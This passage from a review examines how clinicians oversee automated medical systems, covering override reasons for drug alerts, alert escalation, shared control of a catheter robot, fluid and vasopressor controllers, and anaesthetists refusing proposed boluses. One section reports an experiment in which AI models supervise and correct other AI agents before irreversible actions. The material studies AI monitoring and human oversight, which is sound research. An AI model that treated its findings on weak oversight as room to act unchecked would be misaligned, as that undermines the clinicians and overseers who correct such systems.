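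This matters for Sato's protocol, which requires a written reason before a clinician can approve a medical action. The requirement might still produce a useful record, but designers shouldn't assume that it makes people more careful. A near-hard stop that the same research group tested on another pair of drugs did change what clinicians ordered, but also delayed some treatment that patients needed.

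The recorded reasons are often poor. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007) examined 291,890 overrides at six US Veterans Affairs medical centres, where prescribers had to type a reason for overriding any warning classed as critical. The field was blank for 53% of these. The software probably accepted the space bar or enter key as a reason, and Sato's check for an empty field could have the same weakness.

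Pharmacists on the research team judged that only 20% of the critical overrides had a useful reason. They counted a reason as useful if it showed that the prescriber knew about the interaction and had done something to reduce the risk. "Patient has been taking combination" did not qualify, because it didn't show whether the patient had tolerated the drugs. Only about 43% of the reasons that prescribers entered were useful. The overrides may still have been right, since a prescriber can make a sound decision and explain it badly.

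Menus prevent blank reasons, but prescribers can still choose irrelevant ones. Wright and colleagues collected 2.8 million overrides of drug interaction warnings from ten US healthcare organisations in 2016. About 2 million included a reason chosen from a menu, which had between 3 and 100 options. In almost 85,000 cases the reason had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant", because many organisations used one list for every kind of warning. Some prescribers were probably picking any reason that would dismiss the warning.

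The most common type of reason, given for about 796,000 overrides, was that the prescriber would monitor the patient or take precautions. Only one organisation let prescribers order the monitoring from the warning, and only for a few interactions, so otherwise they had to remember to order it separately. Other prescribers chose reasons such as "Defer to pharmacist", but the software did not necessarily notify the pharmacist, so a reviewer could easily mistake such an entry for an escalation.

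These totals depend heavily on one organisation, which supplied about two-thirds of the reasons. They also provide little evidence about emergencies. Prescribers gave urgency as the reason in only 5,220 cases, but just four organisations offered that option.

Reasons can be accurate for one kind of warning and useless for another. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) looked at six intensive care units in one hospital, where clinicians could label a warning as inaccurate when they overrode it. They did so in 268 of 26,501 overrides. Two reviewers checked 93 of these against the patients' charts:

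| Type of warning | Overrides checked | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 48 | 40 (83%) |
| Dose | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |

All 15 interaction warnings were accurate. The clinicians may have meant that the danger was acceptable because the patient was under close observation, which is a different and possibly fair reason. Under the reviewers' criteria, any override that left the patient at risk from the interaction was inappropriate, however rare the harm.

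The allergy results are more encouraging because they identify warnings the hospital could fix, though collecting good override reasons achieves little unless someone is responsible for acting on them. Many patients had already taken the drug safely, and some records listed the wrong ingredient. Staff corrected only one of these allergy entries during the patient's stay in intensive care, so the same false warning could appear again at the next order.

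A missing reason may be a sign that an override was inappropriate. *The frequency of inappropriate nonformulary medication alert overrides in the inpatient setting* studied overrides of warnings about drugs outside the hospital's approved list. Pharmacists judged about 17% of 206 overrides inappropriate, and were more likely to do so when the reason was left blank. A hospital that can't review every override could start with those that have no reason recorded.

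Unlike a doctor dismissing a warning, an anaesthetist who stops a bolus has noticed a problem and already has a reason in mind, so her entries may be better. She is also busier, which could make them worse, and the studies of drug warnings can't show which effect is stronger. If she picks her reason from a short list, the options should be specific to the device, such as "reading unreliable" or "moving the patient". The "Inaccurate warning" paper cites earlier work in which tailoring the list of reasons raised the rate of appropriate responses by about 12%.

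### Do automatic messages speed up treatment?

The best evidence that notification works comes from alerts about laboratory results. In *Improving Response to Critical Laboratory Results with Automation*, Kuperman, Teich and colleagues (1999) tested a computer system that checked patients' laboratory results and medications for 12 dangerous conditions. The system automatically paged the covering physician for a randomly chosen group of patients and sent no page for the others. The analysis covered 192 alerts, 94 with a page and 98 without.

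Paging cut the median time between the result becoming available and a physician ordering appropriate treatment by 38%, from 1.6 hours to 1.0 hour. The means were much longer, at 4.1 hours with the page and 4.6 hours without it, so some patients in both groups waited a very long time.

The effect on patients is less certain. Dangerous conditions resolved sooner in the paging group, but neither that difference nor the difference in adverse events was statistically significant. With fewer than 100 alerts in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Half an hour may also matter little for many abnormal results.

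Paging made more difference for results that did not meet the laboratory's own criteria for urgent reporting, probably because staff were already telephoning about the worst results. An automatic message may similarly add little when the supervisor is already in the operating theatre, and much more when they are elsewhere in the hospital.

Faster alerts do not always lead to prompt action. *Comparison of warfarin therapy clinical outcomes* describes a hospital that replaced manual reporting of dangerous warfarin results with automated text messages. Among patients whose dose doctors later reduced, the share with a new prescription on the same day rose from 7.0% (16 of 230) to 10.8% (20 of 186), a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors may have told some patients to skip a dose without writing a new prescription, which these figures would not count, but they are not evidence that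 the texts greatly improved care.

Some studies follow an alert only until someone acknowledges it. Dziadzko, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems*, randomly varied whether intensive care clinicians received sepsis alerts by pager, smartphone or the electronic record. They measured time to acknowledgement, fatigue and the clinicians' preferences. These measures could help a hospital choose a device, but they don't show whether patients received antibiotics sooner.

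### When nobody answers the first message

Evidence on escalating unanswered alerts is even weaker. No study here randomly assigned patients to have unanswered alerts passed to a second person, so the benefit of doing so is unknown.

Existing systems can also be slow. In *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors*, the system alerted the nurse only after a surgical patient's vital sign had been abnormal for 10 minutes. It sent a reminder 15 minutes later and alerted the senior nurse if nobody had responded within 30 minutes of the first alert, about 40 minutes after the problem began. The initial delay is sensible on a ward, where a loose sensor or a walk to the bathroom can cause a brief abnormal reading, but these intervals would be too long for a disputed bolus that takes six minutes.

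In a related study of wearable sensors, *Outcomes of Vital Sign Monitoring of an Acute Surgical Cohort*, staff responded to 58 of 78 alerts. Their responses show how little an acknowledgement can mean:

| Response | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Repeated the full set of observations | 19 |
| Took no action | 13 |
| Reviewed the patient and found them well | 10 |
| Reattached the sensor's electrodes | 8 |
| Started treatment for suspected sepsis | 5 |
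| Referred the patient to a senior clinician | 3 |

Some of the 13 alerts with no action may have been false alarms, but nobody can tell from the record.

At the 74% response rate, the value of the medium hold in the earlier worked example depends on the timeout default. The hold would be worthwhile if unanswered actions went ahead, but not if the system cancelled them. This comparison is biased in favour of the hold, because the ward nurses had far longer than two minutes to respond.

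Clear rules about who must call back may help more than a new device. *Evaluating the Impact of Emergency Department Length of Stay* reports that a military training hospital introduced a standard procedure for paging consultants from its emergency department. The average wait for a return call fell from about 55 minutes to 20, and patients spent less time in the department. This was a before-and-after comparison over a few months, so changes in staffing or patient numbers may explain part of the improvement. The shorter stays also don't show that patients recovered better.

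Delays often start with a message to the wrong person. *Push notifications for critical labs results*, a pilot project in intensive care, found that laboratory staff completed most urgent calls within about 10 minutes. The staff often attributed slower calls to contacting the wrong clinician or getting no call back. Sending messages faster does not correct an out-of-date contact list, so for an urgent dispute the system should take its contacts from the current rota and start with somebody already near the patient.

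## Simulator and laboratory experiments with human supervisors

A message that reaches the right person helps only if that person can judge the problem and act in time. Most simulator and laboratory experiments on this are about takeovers.

### Sharing control of a catheter

The experiment closest to emergency care is the catheter navigation study that Fischer and colleagues published in November 2026. The 13 participants were ten specialists in treating the blood vessels of the brain, a trainee in general interventional radiology and two medical students. They steered a guidewire about 425 mm through a 3D-printed copy of one patient's arteries, from the arch of the aorta into one of two arteries in the neck. They used live X-ray images and had four minutes for each run.

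The operator of a guidewire can push or pull it and can turn it. The modes differed in who controlled these movements.

| Mode | Who steers | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | Clinician, in the same room | 100% |
| Direct robot control | Clinician, from a control room | 95% |
| AI advice | Clinician, with recommended movements on a screen | 92–97% |
| AI rotation | Agent turns the wire, clinician advances it | 92–97% |
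| AI translation | Agent advances the wire, clinician turns it | 38% |
| Copilot, preset section | Agent steers one fixed stretch, clinician the rest | 92% |
| Copilot, clinician's choice | Agent steers whenever the clinician holds down a button | 97% |
| Full autonomy | Agent | 23% |

Runs succeeded much more often with a clinician involved than under full autonomy. But clinicians who steered the same robot without any AI succeeded in 95% of runs. If the clinicians divided their copilot runs evenly between the two versions, 97% means one failure in 39 runs, against four in 78 for direct control, and that difference could easily be chance. The clinicians compensated for a poor agent, but there is no sign that it helped them do better than they could without it.

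The agent didn't save time either. Successful runs took a median of 64 seconds with direct robot control, 72 seconds with the two copilot modes combined, and 85 seconds when the agent handled the rotation. None of the shared modes differed significantly from direct control. Full autonomy took 60 seconds, but that figure leaves out the 77% of runs that failed. Working by hand took 29 seconds, although participants always did those runs last, when they had the most practice. For a stroke patient, the extra 35 seconds with direct robot control would matter much less than a transfer to another hospital, which remote control might avoid.

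When clinicians could choose, they most often gave the agent control at the start, in the aortic arch. They also used it near the fork between the arteries to the right arm and the neck, often after failing to get past it themselves. They took control back at more scattered places, in many cases apparently to correct the agent after it had steered into the wrong branch. Such an error takes a few seconds and some extra steering to fix in a plastic model, but in a patient, a wire in the wrong vessel could injure the vessel wall. The analysis recorded where clinicians took over, but not how soon after the agent's mistake.

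The most useful result for designers is probably the difference between the two modes that split the movements between clinician and agent. When the agent turned the wire and the clinician advanced it, the clinician could slow down or stop before a fork until the tip pointed the right way. This works rather like a hold, because nothing irreversible happens until the clinician pushes. When the agent advanced the wire, it sometimes pushed before the clinician had finished turning and trapped the wire in wrong branches. A person who shares control with a machine should therefore keep control of the movement that commits the patient to a path.

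Clinicians gave advice alone an average usability score of 53 out of 100, compared with 75 for direct control, and several seemed to rely on the advice less after trying to follow it. The agent makes many small back-and-forth movements before it advances, so its recommendations changed quickly and looked erratic. Participants also had to read them while watching the X-ray image. Fischer and colleagues suggest showing the intended direction at the tip of the wire instead, which might also help a clinician recognise a bad plan before the agent carries it out.

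The model had no blood flow or pulse, and its walls did not stretch like real arteries. Every participant worked with the same anatomy, so the modes might rank differently in a patient with different anatomy.

### A controller that acts before the anaesthetist

Unlike the catheter agent, which needed people to correct it, a machine responded to a simulated haemorrhage much earlier than people did. In *Evaluation of a novel closed-loop fluid-administration system based on dynamic predictors*, Rinehart, Alexander and colleagues (2011) asked 20 anaesthetists, 11 of them trainees, to manage a healthy 40-year-old woman, simulated on a computer screen, during pelvic surgery. Fifteen minutes into the one-hour case, she began to bleed, losing 2,000 mL over 20 minutes. The anaesthetists could give fluid, a painkiller and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five minutes after the bleeding began, the researchers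 told them that the patient was losing a lot of blood.

A week later, the same anaesthetists repeated the case. This time a closed-loop controller secretly gave the fluid, and the simulator ignored the anaesthetists' fluid orders but still responded to their drugs. The researchers also ran the case 20 times with the controller alone. The table gives the averages.

| | Anaesthetists | Controller's fluid, anaesthetists' drugs | Controller alone |
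|---|---|---|---|
| Time of first bolus | 21.5 min | 15.6 min | 16.0 min |
| Total fluid | 1,968 mL | 2,875 mL | 2,675 mL |
| Lowest blood flow from the heart | 3.6 L/min | 4.8 L/min | 4.8 L/min |
| Mean blood pressure | 76 mmHg | 79 mmHg | 79 mmHg |

The controller started fluid about five and a half minutes earlier, on average, than the anaesthetists. The paper is inconsistent about when the clock started, so this gap is more informative than the times themselves. At 100 mL a minute, the patient could lose up to 550 mL of blood during the gap. The anaesthetists also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 5.6 minutes against 1.3 for the controller. Some kept blood flow as steady as the controller did. Because the average includes both quick responders and very slow ones, a hospital setting a timeout would need to plan for the slow ones.

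Part of the delay probably came from which measurements the anaesthetists watched. In a separate test of the same kind of bleeding, the variation in pulse pressure with each breath rose noticeably after about 7 minutes. Heart rate took 13 minutes to change by 10%, and blood pressure took 16. The controller relied mainly on the variation in pulse pressure. The anaesthetists also had it on their screens, but Rinehart and colleagues point out that clinicians have traditionally focused on blood pressure. The anaesthetists kept blood pressure almost as steady as the controller did.

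The five and a half minutes therefore measure how long people took to notice the problem and decide to treat it without a prompt, not how long an anaesthetist would take to approve a bolus that a controller had already proposed. A proposal would itself draw attention to the bleeding, so a hold with an alert might lose much less time. But a machine that waited for a person to notice the bleeding unprompted would lose most of its advantage.

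The experiment doesn't measure overrides, because the anaesthetists didn't know that a controller was running and couldn't refuse or stop its boluses. Even a correct decision to withhold fluid would have had no effect. The case also favoured the controller, because the patient was bleeding and needed fluid, and nothing happened that would have made a refusal correct.

Rinehart and colleagues tested false readings, but without human supervisors. They shifted the controller's main measurement by up to 10 percentage points, and the amount of fluid it gave hardly changed. These errors were small biases and random fluctuations, unlike the false reading in the bleeding patient with an irregular heartbeat. The paper does not show how the controller would cope with a sudden irregular rhythm. It also gives a good reason for human supervision. The controller could not choose blood instead of ordinary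 fluid, so during a slow, steady bleed it might keep a patient's vessels full until she died of anaemia.

Another reason for caution about the controller's results is that the researchers used the same patient database to build the controller and part of the simulator, so an error in the data could have gone unnoticed. Rinehart and one co-author also co-own a patent filing on the system.

The two experiments differ mainly in how reliable the machine was and how visible its mistakes were. A clinician can see a guidewire enter the wrong artery, but early blood loss is hard to detect from the usual vital signs. This fits the pause condition, in which human review is worth more when the machine is often wrong and the person can recognize its mistakes.

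### Experience with the machine

An experienced doctor may still be a beginner with a particular machine. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) studied how familiarity with a robot affects when people intervene. The 27 participants were staff and doctoral students from an Australian research agency and a university. The researchers classed 11 as novices, 11 as intermediate and 5 as experienced. Each participant watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by giving it a new destination.

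Everyone saw the same recording of the robot until they intervened. To measure the effect of each intervention, the researchers then ran the simulation forward and compared how much ground the robot covered with how much it covered without help.

Novices intervened earlier than intermediate and experienced users, often when the robot paused or came close to a wall. Experienced users gave the robot more time to recover by itself. Their help also worked better because they directed it away from the obstacle. Novices and intermediates sometimes sent it on a detour or into a narrow tunnel. Robots helped by experienced or intermediate users covered more ground than robots left alone, but help from novices made no significant difference.

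In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made no serious mistake until late in the run, when it chose to go back through a long tunnel instead of exploring a short new one. Most participants had already used their single intervention or failed to recognise the mistake.

Novices also rated their confidence about as high as experienced users did (7.0 and 6.8 out of 10), while intermediates rated theirs at 4.2. A supervisor's confidence would therefore be a poor guide to whether their judgement should prevail in a dispute, though only 19 people answered this question.

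These findings should be applied to medicine with caution. A robot stuck in a tunnel loses only time, so it is sensible to wait and see if it recovers, but a surgical instrument drifting towards the bowel may do permanent harm before it corrects itself. The experienced group was also very small, and the statistical analysis appears to treat each person's four tunnels as independent observations, which could make the differences look more certain than they are.

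The results are still evidence against sending every dispute to the most senior doctor, as Sato's protocol does for medical decisions. A consultant who has never seen the controller fail may intervene too early or choose the wrong remedy. A less senior colleague who uses the controller every day may be better at judging whether it will recover, though not necessarily at judging what the patient needs. Practice with simulated failures, which the FDA recommends, could give the consultant some of that experience.

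### How a machine should get attention

Most of Jiang and colleagues' participants wanted the robot to ask for help, and novices felt this most strongly. How the robot asks therefore matters, particularly in a noisy room. In *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments*, Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues (2025) compared speech with lights on a robotic crash cart (a trolley of emergency drugs and equipment). The robot helped staff find supplies by naming the right drawer aloud or blinking a light on it.

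The comparison took place during a medical training event, where 115 nurses, doctors and other staff worked in teams of nine or ten. Each team had 15 minutes to treat a mannequin representing a 12-month-old boy whose heart stopped during the exercise. Actors playing relatives cried, shouted and interrupted. The researchers randomly assigned participants to sessions with the talking cart, the cart with lights or an ordinary cart, and ran four sessions with each. Two physician assistants secretly operated the robot, so the experiment tested a way of communicating rather than an autonomous machine.

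Staff who used the talking cart reported less effort than those who used the cart with lights (p = 0.021) or the ordinary cart (p = 0.019). They also reported less mental demand than those who used the cart with lights. But the overall test across the workload measures was not significant (p = 0.086), and only 45 of the 115 participants returned the workload questionnaire. Each version was used in only four sessions, so one unusually calm or chaotic team could also have affected the averages.

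Speech may have an advantage in an emergency because people can listen while looking at the patient. If a controller held a disputed bolus, a short spoken message might reach the anaesthetist sooner than a light on the pump. However, Tanjim and colleagues did not measure how quickly people found supplies, so even the benefit for that task is uncertain. One of the hidden operators asked for a volume control so that the robot could be heard in loud rooms, and a ward full of talking machines would make each one harder to hear.

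People were slightly more frustrated with the robot than with the ordinary cart, although this may be due to chance. One possible reason is that they asked for items the cart didn't contain and the robot couldn't indicate this. A controller that can't carry out a clinician's instruction should signal this immediately, or the clinician may wait for something that won't happen.

### When the supervisor is another AI

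An AI supervisor can check every action without getting tired, and DxDirector already uses one to detect emergencies. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested how well such supervisors intervene while an agent is working. The agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock for a simulated online shop, and no people took part.

Five AI models each supervised 87 recorded runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let the agent proceed or replace the action with a different one. It could replace only one action per run and did not know how the run would end. The original agent then continued alone from that point, and this continuation was run five times.

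For comparison, the researchers restarted the agent at the same point with its original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help. The table shows how many percentage points higher the success rate was with each supervisor than with these unaided restarts.

| Supervisor | Effect on failing runs | Interventions in succeeding runs | Effect on succeeding runs |
|---|---|---|---|
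| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | 0.0 |

The supervisors rescued many failing runs and did no measurable harm to runs that would have succeeded. Most of their unnecessary interventions replaced the agent's refund or email with their own, and the agent still finished the job. An unnecessary interruption could do more harm in an emergency, where the patient gets worse while waiting.

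False alarms would also make up a larger share of interventions in practice. About 71% of these runs were heading for failure, so a supervisor that intervened was usually right. If only 2% of runs failed, and a supervisor intervened in all of those and in 12% of the others, it would intervene in 20 failing runs and about 118 successful ones out of every 1,000. Only about one intervention in seven would be justified, and a clinician who had to review every intervention might soon stop looking carefully.

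GPT-6.1 Sol was much better at explaining failures than at preventing them. Its single correction raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it had seen the complete run and knew that it had failed, but by only 30.6 points when it supervised live. Canale and Soulis found that its live interventions tended to come early and usually made the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. Jiang and colleagues' novices also gained little from stepping in early. The other three models that did both tasks showed no significant gap, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol. Even so, convincing accident analyses alone are not a good enough reason for a hospital to choose an AI supervisor.

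### Why simulated errors may be easier to catch

Participants in most of these experiments had good reason to expect failures. The catheter agent failed so often that clinicians could not have come to trust it completely, and each of the four tunnels contained a planned failure. A medical device good enough to sell should fail much less often, and because of automation bias, clinicians may be worse at catching errors from a reliable controller than from an unreliable one.

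Rare errors are difficult to study even in a simulator. If 2% of a fluid controller's boluses are wrong and each takes six minutes, an anaesthetist would have to watch continuous boluses for five hours, on average, to see one error. Researchers usually shorten this time by adding more errors, which also makes people more alert. A better test would give participants several ordinary cases with a working controller before one with a false reading, without telling them that the controller might fail.

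Simulators are well suited to comparing designs. Every anaesthetist can face the same irregular heartbeat with the same controller, half with a spoken alert and half without. If one group stops the controller's bolus sooner, the alert is the likely reason, although anaesthetists may take a very different amount of time with a real patient.

### Do people notice errors at all?

Experiments that deliberately give clinicians faulty advice provide the clearest evidence on whether people notice errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Advice from an ordinary model raised their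 accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while advice from a biased model lowered it by about 11.

One biased model, for example, diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw an explanation, with colour marking the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model. With the biased model, the colour could mark areas unrelated to the disease, which should have been a warning. Accuracy still fell by about 9 points among clinicians who saw explanations, and the difference from those who saw none could be due to chance. Showing an anaesthetist the controller's reasons for a bolus may therefore be less protective than it sounds, especially if she has only seconds to read them.

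Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong automated advice. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating for 82% of the images when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Reading mammograms is not urgent, so time pressure can't explain these errors.

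Good writing can also make false information persuasive. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which polished but fabricated research summaries convinced acute care physicians to act on them. Supervising a machine at the bedside is a different task, but a fluent reasoning trace might have a similar effect.

A trial with real patients shows in more detail which errors people miss. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 children leaving an emergency department to have discharge documents made from a standard template or drafted by an AI model. The analysis covered 117 of them, including 58 with AI drafts. Clinicians reviewed each draft before signing it, removing 18 of 22 statements that the child's record did not support but correcting only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model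 had expanded wrongly.

An unsupported statement may stand out because the doctor has just seen the child and knows it isn't true, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation can look normal. For instance, "MS" can stand for morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate, both real drugs. The numbers are small, but the gap between 82% and 27% is too large for chance to explain easily.

None of the discrepancies in the final medical records was seriously consequential, and families understood both kinds of document about equally well. The trial is therefore evidence that clinicians checked the drafts incompletely, but not that patients were harmed. It also shows that edits are a weak measure of oversight. Clinicians changed 48 of the 58 drafts, which would look diligent in an audit log, but most of the wrong abbreviations remained. A reviewer has to compare the signed document with the patient's record to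 find them.

Human review can also remove good material. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports on a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases with and without AI drafts. The edited drafts scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, better than notes written without AI (4.03) but slightly worse than the drafts before editing (4.34). The physicians took a median of 32 seconds per note with a draft, less than half their usual time, which leaves little time for careful checking. Cutting a few words from a note is usually harmless, but a supervisor who refuses a correct bolus may harm the patient.

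Review does not always save time either. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a small randomised trial at a Japanese eye department, in which 17 physicians wrote discharge documents for six simulated patients. Those who edited AI drafts finished summaries about a minute sooner on average than the others, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower. They took longer to write referrals.

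An anaesthetist who reviews boluses probably has the same blind spot as the doctors who reviewed discharge summaries. She would very likely question a proposal to give 1,000 mL at once, but 100 mL looks ordinary even if the proposal is based on a false reading. The approval screen should therefore show the heart tracing next to the proposed dose, so that she can check for an error without first suspecting one.

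## Patient trials: clinicians refusing or stopping automated treatment

Disputes between clinicians and automated systems arise naturally in patient trials, from real sensors and real operations, but researchers have seldom counted them. The fullest count comes from Gricourt and colleagues' 2022 pilot study of a fluid controller, in which a senior anaesthetist had to approve every bolus. The study enrolled 19 adults having major planned abdominal surgery at two French university hospitals.

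### Why anaesthetists refused 40 boluses

The controller proposed 205 boluses of 100 mL, a median of nine per patient. The anaesthetists accepted 165 (80%) and refused 40. In 26 of the refusals, they judged the input signals invalid because the heart rhythm had become irregular, the pressure wave was poor or the surgery was disturbing the monitor. In the other 14, they thought the measurements on the screen did not justify giving fluid.

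About two-thirds of the refusals concerned the sensors, so the bleeding patient with the irregular heartbeat is a realistic case. The study had excluded anyone with an abnormal rhythm beforehand, so the rhythm problems behind these refusals probably began during the operation, and a check at the start of surgery would have missed them. If the controller had rechecked its signals before every bolus and withheld all 26 proposals that were refused because of the sensors, the anaesthetists would have seen 179 proposals and accepted 92% of them, which is the most such a check could achieve. Software can detect an irregular heartbeat fairly easily, but recognising that the surgery is disturbing the monitor would probably be harder.

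The 40 refusals cannot be counted as 40 errors averted, because nobody gave those boluses. The study used the anaesthetist's judgement as the standard for the controller, but Gricourt and colleagues cite earlier research in which physicians correctly predicted a patient's response to fluid only about half the time. If the anaesthetists in this study did no better, around seven of the 14 refusals on clinical grounds could have been mistakes.

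Even when a clinician refused a bolus because the controller had relied on a false reading, the patient may still have needed the fluid. Acceptance doesn't prove that a bolus was correct either, because the clinician may have accepted it out of automation bias.

Researchers could settle some of this by randomising the disputed boluses. When an anaesthetist refused a bolus on clinical grounds but considered it safe, a computer would decide at random whether the patient received it, and the team would measure how much more blood the heart pumped afterwards. This seems ethically feasible for stable patients because each bolus is only 100 mL. It would estimate q, the chance that the person deciding is correct, which none of the trials described here does.

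Every bolus in the pilot had to wait for approval, but the paper doesn't report for how long, so any harm from the delay is unknown. The researchers recorded no adverse events related to the controller.

### Why the pilot stopped early

An independent committee stopped the study after 19 patients because too few had met its threshold for agreement, not because a patient came to harm. A patient counted as a success only if the anaesthetist accepted at least 95% of the proposed boluses. The study could continue beyond 19 patients only if at least 17 were successes, but 11 were.

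The rule was very strict, since any patient with fewer than 20 boluses failed after a single refusal. If the anaesthetists had refused just 3% of boluses, about a quarter of patients with nine boluses would still have had at least one refusal. That is four or five patients in 19, when the rule allowed two. Gricourt and colleagues themselves call the target over-ambitious. The trial's early end is therefore weak evidence that the controller is unsafe, though a refusal rate of one in five is a good reason to keep it supervised.

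The refusals were also unevenly spread across patients. In three of the first five, anaesthetists refused between 38% and 47% of the boluses. Gricourt and colleagues suspect that the anaesthetists were still learning to use the controller and recommend a learning period of five to ten patients. Similarly, novices in the simulated tunnels intervened earlier than experienced users. However, poor signals in a few patients could also explain the pattern.

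### Stopping a bolus instead of approving it

In the 2015 study by Rinehart and colleagues, a similar controller started each bolus by itself, and the anaesthetist could stop it. The patients were having surgery on the liver, pancreas or spleen at a hospital in California. The table compares the two arrangements.

| | 2022 pilot | 2015 study |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetist's role | Approves every bolus | Can stop any bolus |
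| If she does nothing | No fluid | The bolus runs |
| Patients treated by the controller | 19 | 25 |
| Boluses refused or stopped | 40 of 205 (20%) | 34 (14% or 16%) |
| Extra boluses she started | 5 | 18 |
| Reasons reported | Yes | No |

There are two percentages for the 2015 study because it is unclear from the paper whether the 214 boluses the controller gave include the 34 that anaesthetists halted "before or during delivery". The anaesthetists stopped 16% of the boluses if the 34 are included and 14% if they are not.

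Clinicians refused boluses more often when the machine asked for approval than when they had to step in to stop them, but the difference is small enough to be chance, and the hospitals, operations and software versions differed. A lower rate also doesn't mean that fewer boluses were wrong, because any bad bolus the anaesthetist didn't notice in the 2015 study would have run without being counted.

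The controller's log recorded each stop, but the paper doesn't give the reasons, so we can't tell how many involved a false reading. The anaesthetists overruled individual boluses much more often than they changed the controller's goal. They left it at the standard target 92% of the time, and nobody used the continuous-infusion setting meant for emergencies.

### Did the machine or the anaesthetist choose better boluses?

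Rinehart and colleagues measured how much stroke volume (the blood pumped with each beat) rose after each bolus, and scaled the rise up to a 500 mL bolus. The scaled rise averaged 14% after the controller's boluses and 6.8% after the 18 that anaesthetists started.

The difference favoured the controller but was not statistically significant. Responses varied widely, with standard deviations of 29 and 28 percentage points. If each bolus is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 points in the anaesthetists' favour to about 21 in the controller's.

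The comparison would be unfair even with more boluses. The anaesthetists gave theirs when the controller had not started one, so they were probably treating patients whose measurements predicted a weak response. They may also have had other aims, such as preparing for blood loss they expected in the next few minutes. The comparison also leaves out the 34 boluses that anaesthetists halted, which matter most for judging overrides, because a stopped bolus has no full response to measure.

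In the study, a refusal could easily seem justified by chance. Of the controller's 214 boluses, 137 raised the scaled stroke volume by at least 15%, its standard target, and 77 (36%) did not. If an anaesthetist stopped boluses at random, about 36% of those stopped would have missed the target. Overrides show skill only if the share of stopped boluses that would have missed is higher than that. Even a bolus that misses the target is not necessarily a mistake, because the controller uses the result to correct its next prediction.

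These corrections may have worked. The average response was about 10% for a patient's first three boluses, 12% for the next four and 18% from the eighth onwards, but the scatter was again so wide that the increase could be chance. If the trend is real, it supports a design in which the anaesthetist approves the first few boluses and can only interrupt after that.

The study also compared the 25 patients with 25 similar ones whose anaesthetists gave fluid by hand. Patients treated with the controller spent 95% of the operation in the range where more fluid would probably not help, compared with 87% for the others. The two groups received similar amounts of fluid and did not differ significantly in complications or time in hospital. The researchers matched patients instead of randomising them, and they changed the main outcome after the study began, partly because an earlier pilot had shown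 stronger effects on the new outcome.

### Bleeding volunteers

Neither fluid study involved an emergency. *Closed-loop- and decision-assist-guided fluid therapy of human hemorrhage*, a 2017 experiment, comes closer to one. Researchers removed blood from seven healthy volunteers on three separate visits and replaced the lost volume by a different method each time. One method gave boluses by a fixed formula. In another, called decision assist, a computer guided the treatment but did not run it alone. In the third, a controller ran the treatment fully automatically.

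| | Fixed formula | Decision assist | Automatic controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid given, per kg of body weight | 30 mL | 5.6 mL | 4.2 mL |
| The same for a 70 kg adult | 2,100 mL | About 390 mL | About 290 mL |
| Reached target blood pressure by 60 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Blood pressure initially fell further with the formula. After 20 minutes, the mean pressure was 57 mmHg, compared with 69 mmHg under the automatic controller.

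Both computer-guided methods used far less fluid than the formula, and decision assist and full automation gave similar results. This suggests that most of the benefit came from adjusting treatment to the patient's response, which a person can do with a computer's advice. But with only seven volunteers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between decision assist and full automation. The person following the advice was also working in a laboratory, whereas the anaesthetists in the simulated haemorrhage had to notice the bleeding themselves, and many were slow to do so. The abstract does not give the number of refusals or the delay between advice and action, which are needed to judge how much is lost by having a person carry out the advice.

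### Controllers for blood pressure

Trials of automatic delivery of norepinephrine, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), are more numerous, and several were randomised. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) combined six randomised trials with 215 participants.

| Outcome | Automatic compared with manual control | 95% confidence interval |
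|---|---|---|
| Time at the target pressure | 34 percentage points more | 20 to 47 more |
| Time with low pressure | 18 points less | 8 to 29 less |
| Time with high pressure | 10 points less | 22 less to 2 more |
| Risk of a major adverse event | 0.73 times as high | 0.15 to 3.44 times |

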